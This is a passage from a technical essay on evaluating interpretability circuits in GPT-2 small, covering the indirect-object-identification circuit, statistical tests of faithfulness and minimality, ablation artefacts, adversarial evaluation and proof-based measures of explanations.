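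Geiger (2025) later brought causal scrubbing, path patching and circuit analysis under one theory, *causal abstraction*. Roughly, an explanation in this theory is a simpler causal model that responds to interventions as the network does. The theory makes the methods easier to compare, but the researcher still has to choose the inputs and interventions.

### Statistical tests of six circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) introduces statistical tests for three properties of an ideal circuit: it performs like the model, the model fails without it, and it contains no unnecessary edges.

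- *Equivalence.* On each input, record whether the circuit or the model scores higher. The circuit fails if the data rule out that it wins between 40 and 60 percent of the time.
- *Independence.* Remove the circuit and score the remainder on each input. The circuit fails if the remainder's scores still depend statistically on the intact model's scores.
- *Minimality.* Remove one edge from the circuit and record the average change in score. For comparison, add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and record that change. An edge is unnecessary if the data show that it does not matter more than 90 percent of the random edges do. The circuit fails if it has even one unnecessary edge, after a correction for the number of edges tested.

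Shi and colleagues drew 10,000 random edges for each of the two circuits in GPT-2 small and 1,000 for each of the others. The significance level was 5 percent.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of tokens that are "x" (compiled) | pass | pass | pass |
| Reversing a sequence (compiled) | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (small transformer) | fail | pass | pass |
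| Python docstrings (small transformer) | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI (GPT-2 small) | fail | fail | fail |
| Later years (GPT-2 small) | fail | fail | fail |

The compiled networks have known circuits, so their passing results are a useful check on the tests. The circuits from GPT-2 small fail every test, but some of these failures are more serious than others. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model and ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that always scores 0.01 below the model therefore fails, while one that scores 3 too high on half the inputs and 3 too low on the other half passes.

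The independence test has a similar weakness. In the made-up model, the rest of the model scores 1 on every sentence when route A is removed. A constant is statistically independent of anything, so route A passes even though the rest of the model still gives the right answer. Passing either test means only that the data showed no significant discrepancy, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the tests miss a real one.

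The researchers also compared the published circuits with random ones. The circuits for IOI and later years were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90 percent the size of the full model. Removing the circuit also did more damage than removing an equally large random circuit from the rest of the model. These tests are much easier, and they support the claim that the published circuits contain important parts of the mechanism.

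Oddly, removing the published circuits for the IOI and later-years tasks did more damage than removing the whole model when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts. Shi and colleagues suspect artefacts of the dataset, and the effect disappeared with zero ablation. Opposing components outside a circuit could also produce it. In the made-up model, removing both routes leaves N running and gives −2, while removing everything gives 0. This might not explain the IOI result, because the published circuit already includes the two best-known opposing heads. In any case, greater damage from removing a circuit is weak evidence that the circuit contains everything relevant.

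In their minimality tests, Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges from the circuit for later years, and about 20 percent from the IOI circuit, with little change in faithfulness. So idle parts are a problem in published circuits, even in the IOI circuit, which passed Wang and colleagues' own, weaker minimality criterion.

However, Shi and colleagues' stricter test would probably reject some backup edges as well as some idle ones, without distinguishing between them. It removes one edge at a time while the rest of the circuit is running, so a backup head's edges should look unimportant as long as the name movers work. A researcher who removes every edge that fails the test will move towards a smallest sufficient subgraph, even if that isn't the goal.

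### Sentences in which both names occur twice

The rule "output the name that is not repeated" is about as minimal as an explanation can be, and it suffices for every ordinary IOI sentence. It also makes a definite prediction about sentences that repeat the indirect object too, because both names are then excluded and none is left to output.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction on GPT-2 small in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. One of their prompt variants inserts "Mary was happy" between the opening clause and the clause where John gives the drink, so both names occur twice. Another also adds "Mary sat on a bench", so Mary occurs three times and John twice. They ran the full model and the published IOI circuit on 200 sentences of each type.

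| Sentences | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | 90% |
| Mary occurs twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 129% |
| Mary occurs three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 259% |

If GPT-2 small followed the rule, it would give the two names in the second row equal probability. Instead, the logit difference is 2.118, which makes "Mary" about eight times as probable as "John". A rule that crossed out the most frequent name would predict "John" in the third row, but the model still gives "Mary" a higher probability. Repetition appears to matter, because the logit difference falls with each extra "Mary". However, these sentences are also longer than the originals, which could account for some of the fall.

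The circuit's scores are more surprising than the model's, because researchers believed the circuit implements the rule, yet it does better than the model where the rule fails. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how the circuit is tested. In ordinary IOI sentences, the second "John" is the only repeated name, so the published circuit lets the heads that detect repetition read only from that position. The test sets all other paths into these heads to average values. When "Mary" is also repeated, the circuit cannot detect this second repetition and still suppresses "John".

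They call this *S2 Hacking*, after the second mention of the subject. It is clearest in S-inhibition head 8.6, which divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the full model but attends mostly to "John" in the circuit. In effect, the experimenter has built into the circuit which name to rule out.

The missing paths had little effect on ordinary IOI sentences, so any reasonable minimality test on those sentences would have dropped them. These paths matter only when the other name is repeated too. Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the two variants and found all the original heads again, plus some extra edges. The edge overlap was 92 percent for one variant and 85 percent for the other. They conclude that the IOI circuit generalises surprisingly well. The reuse of the heads supports this conclusion, but the circuit's high scores do not, because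 they come from an artefact of the ablation.

Changing a single word gives a cleaner comparison. In "Later, John and Mary went to Cedar Park. John gave a drink to", replacing "Cedar" with "Mary" makes both names occur twice and leaves everything else the same. Across 128 matched pairs of prompts, from eight templates and 16 pairs of names, the model's accuracy fell only from 95.4 to 94.5 percent. The logit difference fell by 0.23 on average, a small but statistically significant amount.

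The duplicate token heads responded to the extra "Mary", putting 0.53 to 0.57 of their attention from that position on the earlier "Mary", compared with almost none when the word was "Cedar". But the S-inhibition heads still attended mostly to the second "John", and the name movers mostly to "Mary". So detecting a repeated name is not enough to make the model suppress it. Suppression probably also depends on how the S-inhibition heads select between two repeated names, but attention patterns alone cannot show this, and nobody patched these heads in the matched pairs.

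A rule like "output the name that is not acting in the last clause" predicts the right answers in all these sentences. It is not exactly the model's rule either, because if it were, the extra "Mary" would have no effect. The original rule was easy to refute because it is short, and its failure shows where to look next. It made no errors on ordinary IOI sentences, but that was never good evidence that GPT-2 small follows it.

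### Worst cases and proofs

The results so far are mostly averages, and a circuit that matches the model on average can still be badly wrong on particular sentences. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the inputs on which a circuit's output differs most from the model's, measured by KL divergence under resampling ablation. They tested the published circuits for IOI, predicting later years and completing Python docstrings. The IOI and docstring circuits failed to match the model even on some ordinary inputs from the original task.

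Unlike the failure with two Marys, this one needs no new type of sentence. It bears on minimality because a part that matters on 1 sentence in 100 has little effect on average error, so a search that minimises that average can drop it. Checking the sentences with the largest errors would show that the circuit needs the part.

A proof goes further, because it covers inputs that nobody has tried. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, also from 2024, Gross and colleagues judge an explanation by how much it helps to prove a lower bound on the model's accuracy. They measure the length of the proof, meaning the computation needed to check it, and the tightness of the bound. Running the model on every possible input proves its exact accuracy, but for sequences of four numbers from 0 to 63, this takes 64⁴ runs, or about 17 million. Understanding the mechanism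 should allow a shorter proof.

In the made-up IOI model, suppose we know that route A always adds 3, that route B never lowers the logit difference, and that N lowers it by at most 2. Then

logit difference ≥ 3 + 0 − 2 = 1

so the model always prefers the right name. The proof does not need to explain how route B works, but it cannot simply ignore N. An ablation test of route A removes N and reports 3, whereas a proof about the intact model has to allow for the most harm that N could do. Leaving something out makes the proof shorter and the bound looser, and a fuller account of B and N would raise the bound from 1 to the true value of 4. This seems a fairer way to reward brevity than counting components.

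Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on small transformers they had trained to output the largest number in a sequence. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent structure. A proof has to allow for the worst case of each error, and over many steps these worst cases can add up until the bound is useless.

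Later work used the same standard to compare explanations. In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross studied small networks trained on the multiplication table of a mathematical group. Their explanation led to a proof that ran about three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks. They could not get any useful bound from earlier explanations alone. No one has a comparable proof for IOI in GPT-2 small, whose possible inputs are far more varied. Even a good bound on accuracy would not show that an explanation includes every component the model uses, since the bound of 1 above can be proved without any details of route B.

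### A real model or a toy model

In the comments on Shlegeris's post about skip-trigrams, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Chris Olah discussed why researchers would study a large model on a narrow set of sentences if the resulting explanation holds only on those sentences.

Olah worried about explanations that hold on a narrow set of inputs but fail on a wider one. In an early investigation of how language models do arithmetic, Olah looked only at arithmetic expressions and quickly found interesting patterns. The explanation failed on the full training data because the components also did other things, which were often their main function. Olah was far more concerned that the first explanation was misleading than that it was incomplete.

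Greenblatt asked whether this meant that studying a real model on a narrow task is no better than training a small model on that task and interpreting it instead, and mostly agreed with that view. Greenblatt gave IOI as an example. After skimming a large amount of GPT-2-style training text, Greenblatt thought the exact IOI task was not very central to what the model learns. Narrow cases can still be worth studying, for instance to find out why a model behaved strangely in one situation, and the answer will probably have to refer to the model's behaviour elsewhere.

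Olah replied that the toy model might be preferable, depending on the analysis. Large models seem to use *superposition*, in which the same neurons or heads help represent many different features. A study on narrow inputs reveals only some of these features. Researchers can examine everything a toy model was trained on, so their explanation is more likely to be true of that model. It is uncertain how much we can learn from it about real models.

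The evidence on IOI supports both parts of this reply. Head 10.7 looks like a mistake on IOI sentences and makes sense only on general text, as we would expect if Olah's worry is right. Adhikari's tiny networks avoid that problem, but they rely on names in fixed positions, and we can learn little from them about how GPT-2 small detects a repetition. Toy models are the right things to study to find out what is sufficient for a task, but they can't replace experiments on GPT-2 for finding out what GPT-2 does.

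Olah also suggested that a complete description of the mechanism, together with a list of the inputs that will occur, should yield a simpler description for those inputs. For IOI, one would start with heads that can respond to any repeated name, note that only the subject repeats in the chosen sentences, and simplify. The result might be as short as the published circuit, but it would include the conditions under which it stops working.

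### Tests that separate use from sufficiency

The table applies five tests to four proposed circuits for the made-up model with the idle component Z, to show which tests are needed. "Matches" means two logit differences are equal, and "matters" means removal changes the logit difference.

| Proposed circuit | Prefers the right name alone | Matches the model alone | Nothing outside it matters in the full model | Matches the model after the same knockouts | Every part matters in the full model |
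|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| A1, A2, B1, B2 | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| A1, A2, B1, B2, N | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The same five and Z | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

All four circuits pass the usual sufficiency test, but only the circuit in use passes every test. The last column reports a kind of minimality test, the only test that detects Z. It removes each part from the full model, whereas the usual minimality test removes it from the circuit. It therefore keeps N and both routes, which a search for the smallest sufficient subgraph would drop.

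For GPT-2 small, one would need to adapt these tests in several ways:

- Remove heads in groups as well as singly, both inside and outside the circuit, because backups can hide each other's effects. The model has 144 heads and so 10,296 pairs, which is few enough to test them all on a modest number of sentences.
- Repeat the knockouts with more than one replacement value. The +1 and −1 components matter under zero ablation but not under resampling, since their outputs never change.
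- Use causal scrubbing to test what each head supposedly signals. Removing a head can show that it matters, but not whether it signals a name or a position.
- Compare the circuit and the model sentence by sentence, and inspect the worst cases.
- Fix the circuit and its predictions before trying new sentences, including matched pairs in which the indirect object occurs twice. On these sentences the circuit should reproduce the model's hesitation as well as its answers.

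The published IOI circuit fails the last of these tests, scoring 3.174 where the model scores 1.227. A revised circuit would have to let the heads that detect repetition read from every name. It would have more edges than the published one. It would also do worse at the task when Mary occurs three times, as a description of GPT-2 small should.
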